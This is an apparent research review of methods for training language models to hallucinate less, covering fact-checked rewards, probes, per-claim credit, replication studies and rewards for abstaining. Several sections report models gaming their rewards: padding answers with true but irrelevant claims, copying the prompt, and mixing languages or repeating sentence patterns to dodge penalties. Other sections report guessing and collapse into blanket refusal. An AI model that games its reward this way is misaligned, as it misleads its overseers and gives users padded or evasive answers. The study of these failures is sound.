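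VeriScore originally took about two minutes to check an answer, which was too slow for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running many of its steps in parallel. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate its own most accurate answers to about 3,000 prompts, then trained it with the reward on about 4,000 other prompts, sampling four answers to each. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

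| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

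Chen and colleagues chose the version rewarded for precision and relevance, but not for detail, as their main model. After training, it made half as many unsupported claims as before, and more supported ones.

Rewarding precision alone made the answers less relevant, but not less detailed. The version trained for precision and detail scored best with the checker, yet GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers almost two-thirds of the time. The researchers found that general statements that were true but had little to do with the question had raised this version's scores.

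DPO had the same problem when its preference pairs were chosen with VeriScore. Precision reached 67.8%, almost the same as with reinforcement learning, but the win rate was only 37.8%.

Even with the relevance term, padding can raise the total reward. If the policy adds seven true but irrelevant claims to the biography, the first term rises from 8/11 to 15/18, a gain of 0.106, which is slightly more than the whole relevance bonus. The win rate of 54.4% suggests that the main model did not do this often enough to spoil its answers. However, no people checked the answers, and VeriScore supplied both the reward and the final measurements. Chen and colleagues used different language models inside VeriScore for the two purposes, which reduces the risk that the policy learned one checker's quirks, but both versions could still miss the same errors.

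### Reading claims from a model's activations

Searching the web for every claim is expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the searching with probes. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Their idea is that activations can contain information about whether a claim is true, even when the model states the claim without hedging.

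The researchers had Google's Gemma-3-12B model write long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with access to web search, labelled the claims in these answers as supported or hallucinated. The researchers then trained two probes on these labels, one to find claims in a text and one to predict which claims Gemini would label as hallucinated.

When the second probe flags a claim during training, the policy chooses to keep, retract or correct it, and writes any retraction or correction. Another pair of probes estimates how likely this is to resolve the error. The reward is that estimate multiplied by ratings for readability and for staying on topic. These probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy can't raise its reward just by changing its own activations. It could still find wording that misleads the probes.

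With the best of 32 attempts at each correction, hallucinations fell by 58%. This figure has three parts:

- The trained policy hallucinated less even without the probes, which accounts for 10 percentage points.
- Inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounts for 35 points.
- The corrections and retractions themselves account for the other 13.

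Only the first part would remain if a developer deployed the trained model by itself. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as it did before training (63.4, compared with 63.6), so this part did not come from caution.

Prasad and colleagues spent about \$3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost \$344,064. In use, however, the probes caught only 56% of hallucinations. Of those, the policy fixed 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%.

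Using the probes to choose the best of 256 corrections resolved nearly 15 percentage points more hallucinations than using Gemma's own written ratings of them on a scale from 1 to 10. But a probe can use only what the model represents. It might detect that a model is guessing Kalai's birthday, but it would probably miss a common myth that the model has learned as fact. Gemini supplied both the probes' training labels and the verdicts used to calculate the 58%, so its mistakes would not show up in the results.

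### Crediting each claim separately

A single score for a long answer penalises its true claims along with its false ones. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by scoring each claim in the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. GPT-4o splits the reasoning into claims and marks the tokens that express each one. A checker called HHEM then compares each claim with Wikipedia passages supplied with the question and outputs a support score $h$ between 0 and 1. The method converts this to $r = 2h - 1$, which ranges from $-1$ for a fully unsupported claim to $1$ for a fully supported one.

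The checker can be wrong, so the method also estimates how far to trust each verdict. It removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the checker again. A large change $\Delta$ in $r$ suggests that the first verdict really depended on the evidence. In a pilot study with human labels, three different checkers were more accurate on claims where this change was larger. The trust placed in the verdict is

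$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta - 0.16}{0.2}\right).$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning would train every token of an answer with the same strength $A$, which is positive if the answer scored better than others to the same question. FARCA instead trains the tokens of a claim with strength

$$\bar{A} = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|.$$

Suppose an answer does well overall ($A = 1$), but its reasoning contains a false claim with $r = -0.8$. If removing the key sentence changes $r$ by 0.56, then $w$ is 0.88 and $\bar{A}$ is −0.59, so training makes the false claim less likely while reinforcing the rest of the answer. If removing the sentence changes nothing, $w$ is 0.31 and $\bar{A}$ is 0.44, so training reinforces the false claim too.

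The second case may be common for invented details. If the evidence never mentions a detail, the checker will probably give it a low score with or without the key sentence. The method then gives little weight to a correct verdict.

The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models and tested them on four sets of short questions designed to detect hallucination. The figures are averages of the four scores. For three of the sets, the score is the percentage of truthful or correct answers.

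| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Rewards for final answers, mathematics only | 9.7 | 7.4 |
| Rewards for final answers, mathematics and factual questions | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| KnowRL, one factuality score per answer | 22.7 | 18.0 |
| FaithRL, a score for each reasoning step | 23.6 | 18.4 |
| FARCA, a score for each claim | 25.4 | 20.6 |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding correct final answers to factual questions. KnowRL, which also checks the facts in the reasoning but gives the whole text one factuality score, did no better. FARCA gained another 2 to 3 points. Xie and colleagues then removed its two main parts from the Qwen version, one at a time. The average fell by about a point when all the claims in a sentence shared their credit, and by about as much when the method treated every verdict as certain. These gains are consistent but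 small, and none of the tests required long answers, where a mixture of true and false claims is most common.

### How models exploit the checker

A policy can over-optimise a fact-checked reward, just as it can a learned reward model. In *Baichuan-M3*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe two forms of over-optimisation that they had to prevent when training a medical model. The simplest penalty for hallucination is the share of claims that are false, so an answer with two false claims out of 10 has a penalty of 0.2. The model can halve that penalty by adding 10 true but trivial statements, without correcting either error. It can also shorten its answers, leaving out useful advice along with the errors.

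They changed the penalty so that claims with nearly the same meaning count as one, and each claim's weight depends on how closely it matches a sentence in the answer. The penalty also depends on the answer's medical quality: it is close to zero for scores below 0.75 and reaches full strength above 0.95, so that the model learns to give useful advice before it learns to be careful. With this reward, the share of claims contradicted by evidence fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, while the score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. A fixed penalty reduced hallucination by a similar amount but severely reduced the quality of the advice.

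The new weights may not stop padding entirely. They measure how well a claim matches the answer's sentences rather than the question, so a trivial statement with a sentence to itself can still get full weight. Some false claims also never reach the checker, because the small model that the developers used to save time during training extracted only 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 found. The developers also reused earlier verdicts for claims with similar wording, and acknowledge that this can treat two different drug doses as the same.

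Models can also exploit a reward for staying close to a source. In *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used HHEM to reward an insurance model for statements that the supplied text supports. The model began to copy the prompt word for word, which guarantees support but may not answer the customer's question. When the researchers penalised copying, the model avoided overlap with the prompt by mixing Chinese and English. They penalised that too, and it began to repeat sentence patterns, which required a third penalty. The final model's hallucination rate was 0.6%, compared with 2.8% for the starting model. The researchers also used HHEM to measure these rates, so the rates are weak evidence about errors that HHEM misses.

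### Reproducing five methods

Developers of fact-checked rewards usually test them on different models and benchmarks, so it is hard to tell which ones work. Pratuat Amatya and colleagues reproduced five methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), first in the original set-ups and then in a common one:

- FLAME, by Lin and colleagues, trains a model on its own answers to factual prompts and then applies DPO to pairs ranked by precision.
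- FactAlign labels both whole answers and individual sentences as desirable or undesirable.
- KnowRL uses reinforcement learning with rewards for the final answer, its format and the facts in the reasoning.
- FactGRPO is the method of Chen and colleagues.
- FAITH estimates whether the model knows an answer, adds this estimate to the prompt and adjusts the reward to match.

None of the five reproduced in full. The table gives one or two central results for each method.

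| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, factual score on biographies | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| FLAME, helpfulness win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, change in F1 after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, accuracy on questions the released model attempted | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO, precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
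| FAITH, average gain in precision | +1.2 | +0.3 |

FLAME's factual score held up in replication, but its claim to preserve helpfulness did not. The original reward models were unavailable and the original judge had been retired, so using substitutes may explain part of the difference. FactAlign's released model improved on its starting model by 2.7 points. The retrained version got worse, but it was trained without the general-purpose data that the original developers had mixed in.

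KnowRL appears to reproduce well, but its measure of accuracy leaves out questions that the model declines. Out of 500 questions, the released KnowRL version declined 93% and answered two correctly, while the original model declined 10% and answered nine correctly. Accuracy on attempted questions rose only because the KnowRL version attempted so few.

Amatya and colleagues could run only 400 of FactGRPO's roughly 3,706 training steps. They also trained a small adapter, an added set of weights, instead of the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718. The small gain in precision came from about a tenth of the full training, so it doesn't show whether the full method works as published.

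### The common benchmark

For the direct comparison, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all five methods, again using small adapters. They tested the models on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on myths. The models also wrote 495 biographies and answers to 253 factual instructions, which VeriScore checked against web search results.

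VeriScore doesn't measure whether a claim answers the prompt, so the researchers also had a language model remove irrelevant claims. F1 combines precision and recall. For biographies, recall is the number of supported claims divided by 20, capped at 1. The biography with eight supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.53.

| Method | False answers, SimpleQA | Correct answers, TruthfulQA | Biography precision | Precision, relevant claims only | F1, relevant claims only |
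|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.4% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 11.7% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 15.5% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 14.6% | 40.3% | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 53.4% | 23.1% | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 95.1% | 17.0% | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

No method significantly improved accuracy on the short questions, and only two results on long answers were significantly better than the untrained model. One was FAITH's precision of 37.2% on relevant claims, but this model had learned to answer in about three words. Its biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the untrained model. The other was FactGRPO's F1 of 0.342. This gain of 0.017 was no longer significant when the researchers calculated recall out of 23 claims instead of 20.

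FactGRPO answered 5.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly, up from 3.4% for the untrained model, but it declined only 41% of the questions instead of 81%, so its false answers more than tripled. Nearly all of this increase came from the imitation stage, after which the rate of false answers was already 53%. The column of false answers is calculated from the published rates of correct and declined questions.

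Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every model that wrote long answers. When FactGRPO was prompted for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez, it wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. The answer contained nothing about Suarez but received a reward of 0.93 out of a possible 1 for factual precision.

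36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. The reward may not have caused them, since the other models that wrote long answers produced such claims at least as often. But FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of such claims, so longer training could encourage more of them.

### How firm the negative result is

The common benchmark compares training pipelines better than it compares rewards, because the feedback stage hardly changed the models. Compared with results after the initial imitation stage, accuracy on short questions changed by at most 0.7 percentage points, and precision and F1 on long answers by less than three. FactGRPO, for example, already did poorly on TruthfulQA before its reward was used. Larger adapters or longer training might have produced bigger effects, good or bad. Amatya and colleagues ran each method only once, on one fairly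 small model, and they note that larger models might respond differently.

The measurements are also uncertain. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct but only 65% of its rejections were, so true precision may be higher than reported. The relevance filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept and 55% of those it removed, so the real drop in precision is probably smaller than 4 to 15 points.

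Changing the source of evidence affected the results more than changing the method. When the researchers checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers. FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model when checked against the web, but significantly above it when checked against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that web pages supported, and a true claim without evidence counts as false.

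Chen and colleagues provide better evidence about relevance because they trained the model fully and changed only the reward. Without the relevance term, their models stated more facts with higher precision, yet GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers. Checking more claims therefore does not help if the reward measures how much of the text is supported, not whether it truthfully answers the question.

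This problem could arise even with a perfect checker. Suppose a policy is asked for Kalai's birthday and wrongly guesses "15 June". The checker rejects the claim, so the precision term in Chen and colleagues' reward is 0/2, or 0. If the policy instead makes nine true statements about how birth records work, the term is 9/10. "I don't know" contains no claims and also scores 0, so coverage on this question is zero unless the relevance term separates abstention from the false dates. Even then, abstention would score far below the irrelevant statements, because the relevance term has a weight of only 0.1.

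## Rewarding a model for saying it does not know

The fact-checked reward of Chen and colleagues gives "I don't know" no more credit for precision than a wrong birthday. Kalai and colleagues find the same flaw in most tests of language models, and use it to explain why hallucinations persist after training. The usual test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know". If Kalai and colleagues are right, models would keep hallucinating even if training caught every false answer.

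### Tests that pay for guesses

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, among them GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions call for a 3 or 4 if the reply doesn't help the user, and a 5 or 6 if the reply is fair but contains factual errors or hallucinations. A reply that admits ignorance can therefore score lower than one that invents an answer.

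Suppose a model assigns equal probability to all 365 dates as Kalai's birthday. A guess earns 1/365 of a point on average, and abstaining earns nothing. A perfect marker would recognise all 364 wrong dates, but it can only give them zero, the same as "I don't know", so guessing is still the better choice. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns, as long as some answer is right and the number of plausible answers is finite, because at least one answer must then have a chance above zero of being right. Coverage is zero here even though the marker never makes a mistake.

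Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes first, even though it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

The tests don't train the models, and OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers use test scores to choose data, architectures and training methods, and a method that replaces guesses with abstentions looks worse on those tests.

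To illustrate this, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The last two columns show the share of wrong answers, calculated by subtracting the published score with a one-point penalty for errors from the published score without it.

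| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

In all four models, the remedy removed more wrong answers than right ones. It lowered accuracy but raised the score when each error subtracted a point, so a developer's decision to adopt it would depend on which measure they used.

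### When an answer is worth the risk

Let a right answer earn $c$, an abstention $a$ and a wrong answer $w$, with $w \le a < c$. A model whose best answer has probability $p$ of being right expects $pc + (1-p)w$ from giving it. That exceeds $a$ when

$$p > \frac{a-w}{c-w}.$$

| Scoring | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most tests | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-point penalty | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
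| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2/3 |
| Three-point penalty | 1 | 0 | −3 | 3/4 |
| Nine-point penalty | 1 | 0 | −9 | 9/10 |

Subtracting 1 from each of KnowRL's rewards gives 1, 0 and −2 and leaves the threshold unchanged, because only the relative spacing matters. In general, a test designer who wants models to answer only above confidence $t$ can deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. The expected score for answering, $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$, is then positive exactly when $p > t$.

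Any such penalty only sets how much risk of error is acceptable, so some hallucination remains worthwhile even with a perfect marker and 100% coverage. Under the three-point penalty, for example, a model that is 80% sure should answer, and it will be wrong one time in five.

No single level suits every use, because a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question itself, as some human exams do, and doing this in the established benchmarks. A model that adjusts to the stated penalty can then do well at every threshold, and it can still guess when guessing is harmless. They acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use.

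### One rule for countless falsehoods

Nobody can label every wrong date or dissertation title a model might give, but the single rule "do not answer when unsure" covers them all. To teach this rule, developers need known answers for only a sample of questions. If the model learns from that sample to act on its own uncertainty, it can do the same on questions that nobody has checked.

The rule has to depend on confidence, since a penalty on every date would also suppress the birthdays the model would get right. How much a model gains from the rule depends on how well it can tell which questions it would answer correctly. KnowRL's rewards are 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a model would be right on 40% of questions. If it can identify exactly which ones, it answers those, refuses the rest and earns $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.4$ points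 per question. If it can't identify them at all, answering everything earns $0.4 \times 2 - 0.6 = 0.2$ and refusing everything earns 1, so its best policy is to refuse everything.

Evidence from current models is mixed but somewhat encouraging. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA with no mention of scoring, and it declined 63.2% of questions. When they added a short instruction saying that only correct answers earn credit, it declined 1.5%. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, while its wrong answers nearly quadrupled, from 20.8% to 76.7%. It got only about 9% of the additional questions right, compared with 43% of those it had attempted before, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

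The four larger models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose, in all but one case, but they still answered too often. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score with the three-point penalty means that fewer than three quarters of the attempted answers were right, although the instructions made an answer worth giving only if it was more likely than that to be right.

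In long reasoning, a model can also get a fact wrong even though it knows it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, gave 2,500 problems to two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model. When the final answer was wrong, a much larger model looked for the faulty step and, if that step contained a factual error, turned the fact into a separate question for the small model. In nearly 70% of the hallucinated cases, the small model had made a factual error in its reasoning but answered the separate question correctly. Asking such a model beforehand whether it knows the answer would therefore give false reassurance.

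Hu and colleagues tried to catch these errors by giving more credit to steps that agreed with other attempts at the same problem. This raised one model's score on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, from 51.1 with ordinary GRPO to 52.4, but two rival methods reached 53.3 and 54.3. The study covers small models and relies on another model's diagnosis of each error, but it suggests that a single decision to answer or abstain comes too early for a long chain of reasoning.

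### Two rewards or three

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the incentive argument fairly directly in *TruthRL*. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer earned −1. The only difference in a comparison version was that "I don't know" also earned −1.

GRPO samples several answers to a question and reinforces those whose rewards are above the group's average. Suppose the model gives four answers to a birthday question, and one is "I don't know". The table shows how far the reward for abstaining is from the average.

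| The other three answers | Two-way reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 0 | +0.75 |
| One right, two wrong | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| Two right, one wrong | −1 | −0.25 |

The two-way reward never favours abstention. When the model can't answer a question at all, all four responses earn −1 and it learns nothing. When it is sometimes right, training makes it less likely to abstain, and this may carry over to questions it can't answer at all. The three-way reward favours abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches its threshold of one half.

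Abstention followed this pattern during training, soon falling almost to zero with the two-way reward but persisting with the three-way one. Wei and colleagues then tested the models on CRAG and three other sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents. The figures are average percentages of right and wrong answers, and the model declined to answer the rest.

| Model and setting | Before training: right / wrong | Two-way reward: right / wrong | Three-way reward: right / wrong |
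|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Llama, documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Qwen, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
| Qwen, documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |

Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy in all four settings, but it also raised the share of false answers in three of them. Changing the score for "I don't know" from −1 to 0 cut false answers by more than half in every setting.

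On the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no version could answer, Llama trained with the three-way reward declined 84.5% and answered the other 15.5% wrongly. The version trained with the two-way reward hallucinated on nearly all of them. Three language models separately judged the three-way version's answers and found that between 18% and 20% were false on CRAG overall, so the result doesn't depend on using one particular judge.

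Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining. By the formula above, scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%.

| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Moving from the lowest threshold to the middle one reduced right answers by 1.1 points and wrong answers by 7.5 points. The next increase reduced right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by only 3.6. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since answers with a confidence between 50% and 75% should be right more often than not. However, these are separate training runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

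Wei and colleagues tried a more elaborate reward, but it did no better. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and labelled the question as unknown if none was correct. They then gave the model a full point for abstaining on those questions. The share of false answers hardly changed, and the share of correct answers fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the labels went out of date because what the model can answer changes during training.

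### The hallucination tax

Training on mathematics problems usually gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) reports that such training can reduce a model's refusal rate on unanswerable questions by more than 80%.

To make such questions, they had OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition problems by removing essential information or making it vague. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive integers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. The altered version doesn't give the starting number, so many answers are possible. A model with standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

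The remedy replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. Every prompt also included an instruction to give that reply if the model didn't know the answer. Each cell shows the result of standard training, then the result with the mixture.

| Model | Declined, unanswerable mathematics | Declined, unanswerable factual questions | Solved, AMC 2023 competition |
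|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models learned to decline questions in mathematics, and this carried over to factual questions such as where all aliens are located. The smallest model barely learned to decline. Accuracy on easier problems changed little. On MATH-500, for example, three of the four models solved as many problems as before. Scores on the competition fell further, but it has only 40 problems, so a difference of 8 points is about three problems.

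This reward teaches a model to refuse problems that might be flawed, which is narrower than teaching it to refuse whenever it is unsure. On a problem that has an answer, a refusal earns the same as an error, so refusing can help only if the problem might be flawed. If a model can't tell flawed problems from sound ones and 10% are flawed, refusing earns 0.1 on average. Answering earns $0.9p$, where $p$ is the chance of solving a sound problem, so answering earns more whenever $p$ is above one ninth. A model that can recognise sound problems earns the most by answering all of them, even when it has to guess.

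The labels were also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's altered problems and found that about 87% met their criteria, so some of the training may have rewarded refusals of problems that did have answers. All five sets of answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so the tests couldn't show whether a model that declines 99% of unanswerable factual questions had also begun to decline ordinary factual questions.

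### Lost answers and blanket refusal

With any threshold above zero, the model withholds some answers that would have been right. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower with the three-way reward than with the two-way reward. Compared with the untrained models, models trained with the three-way reward were 1 to 4 points less accurate in three settings and more accurate in the fourth.

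An earlier method had a similar drawback. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, added refusals to the preference pairs that train a reward model. They sampled several answers to each arithmetic question from Llama 2 7B Chat, then ranked a refusal above a wrong answer if none was right, and an answer above a refusal if all were right. On new arithmetic questions, wrong answers fell from 59% to 12%, and right answers fell from 36% to 32%.

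On school word problems, the researchers treated a question as within the model's knowledge if its sampled answers mostly agreed, without using known answers. Wrong answers fell from 74% to 40%, but correct answers also fell by almost a third, from 25% to 17%. Agreement between samples is evidently a less reliable way to judge what the model knows than a list of correct answers.

Xu and colleagues also tried direct rewards of 1, 0 and −1. These did worse than their reward model on arithmetic, with 28% right and 32% wrong. Wei and colleagues compared the same kind of reward with Xu's method on factual questions and found that the direct rewards did better. The two studies used different training algorithms, models and questions, so the three scores alone don't determine how well a method works.

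Sometimes a model stops answering almost entirely. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, every KnowRL run that used the published learning rate or skipped the initial imitation stage collapsed into refusals. This is unsurprising given the rewards, since a model that is right on 2% of difficult questions averages −0.94 when it answers them all but gets a reward of 1 for each refusal.

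Imitation can have the same effect. For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained Llama to copy "I don't know" on questions it had always got wrong. Before this training, Llama solved 83% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Afterwards it solved 2.4% and declined to answer 91.3%. The model trained with the three-way reward solved 84.6% and declined 2.7%. Neither model had trained on mathematics.

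### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, runs a benchmark of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its main score adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. A score of 0 means a model gave as many right answers as wrong ones, which implies that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half.

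The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly.

This rate is a share of the questions a model doesn't get right, so a model with a higher rate can still give fewer wrong answers overall. A model that gets 90% of questions right and answers half of the rest wrongly has a rate of 50%, but is wrong on only 5% of all questions. One that gets 20% right and answers a quarter of the rest wrongly has a rate of 25%, but is wrong on 20% of all questions. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. On one list that Artificial Analysis published in 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate at 1%, and the next lowest were 12% and 13%. The most accurate model on the same list, Claude Fable 5.1, got 67% right and had an overall score of 43. If that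 score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 24% wrongly and declined about 9%, which would make its hallucination rate about 73%.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from before and after the change aren't comparable. The gap between MiniCPM5-1B and Claude Fable 5.1 suggests that models vary widely in how readily they guess, but it doesn't show why, because the benchmark doesn't separate the effects of size, training data, rewards and effort settings.

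### Missed errors and bad incentives

Missed errors and poor incentives can both explain hallucination after training, and they are easy to confuse because in both cases a false answer is not penalised. Either the grader misses the error, or it detects the error but scores an honest "I don't know" no higher than the false answer. The two explanations predict different results when researchers change only one part of training.

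| Change | Prediction if missed errors are the cause | Prediction if incentives are the cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every answer, but score abstentions like errors | Far fewer false answers | Guessing continues | Wei and colleagues: from 53% to 63% false (Llama, no documents) |
| Keep the checker, but score abstentions above errors | Little change | Far fewer false answers | Wei and colleagues: 20.5% false instead of 63% |
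| Keep the scoring, but stop the reward model from overrating unfamiliar claims | Fewer false claims | Little change | Kang and colleagues: from 47% to 36% false in biographies, and from 46% to 20% in plot summaries |

The experiments in the first two rows favour the incentive explanation, and the one in the last row favours the missed-errors explanation. These results are compatible because the experiments differed. Wei and colleagues asked short questions with known answers, where a checker misses few errors. Kang and colleagues used a learned reward model to judge free writing, where it can miss many, and their scoring already made it better to omit a doubtful claim than to get it wrong.

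Ordinary preference labels make the two causes hard to separate. A rater who prefers a confident but wrong date to "I don't know" has both missed an error and rewarded a guess. A reward model that penalizes hedging, as all five tested by Fein and colleagues did, can pass both faults on to the model trained with it.

Kalai and colleagues also claim that public leaderboards have shaped the models people use, but none of these experiments tests this. Their survey shows that most tests favour guessing, and their trial of the consistency check shows how accuracy scores could discourage a useful remedy. Neither shows that a developer rejected such a remedy for that reason, or that the rewards companies use internally resemble the public tests.

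The explanations also differ on which errors should remain. If a model has learned a myth as fact, it will repeat it confidently, so rewarding abstention will change little and someone has to mark the myth as wrong. If the model is guessing a birthday, its answers should vary between attempts, and rewarding abstention should help even if no one has labelled that date. In the trial by Kalai and colleagues, abstaining when two answers disagreed removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but only one third from Claude Opus 4.5. On those questions, most of the first three models' errors looked like guesses, while Claude gave most of its false answers twice.
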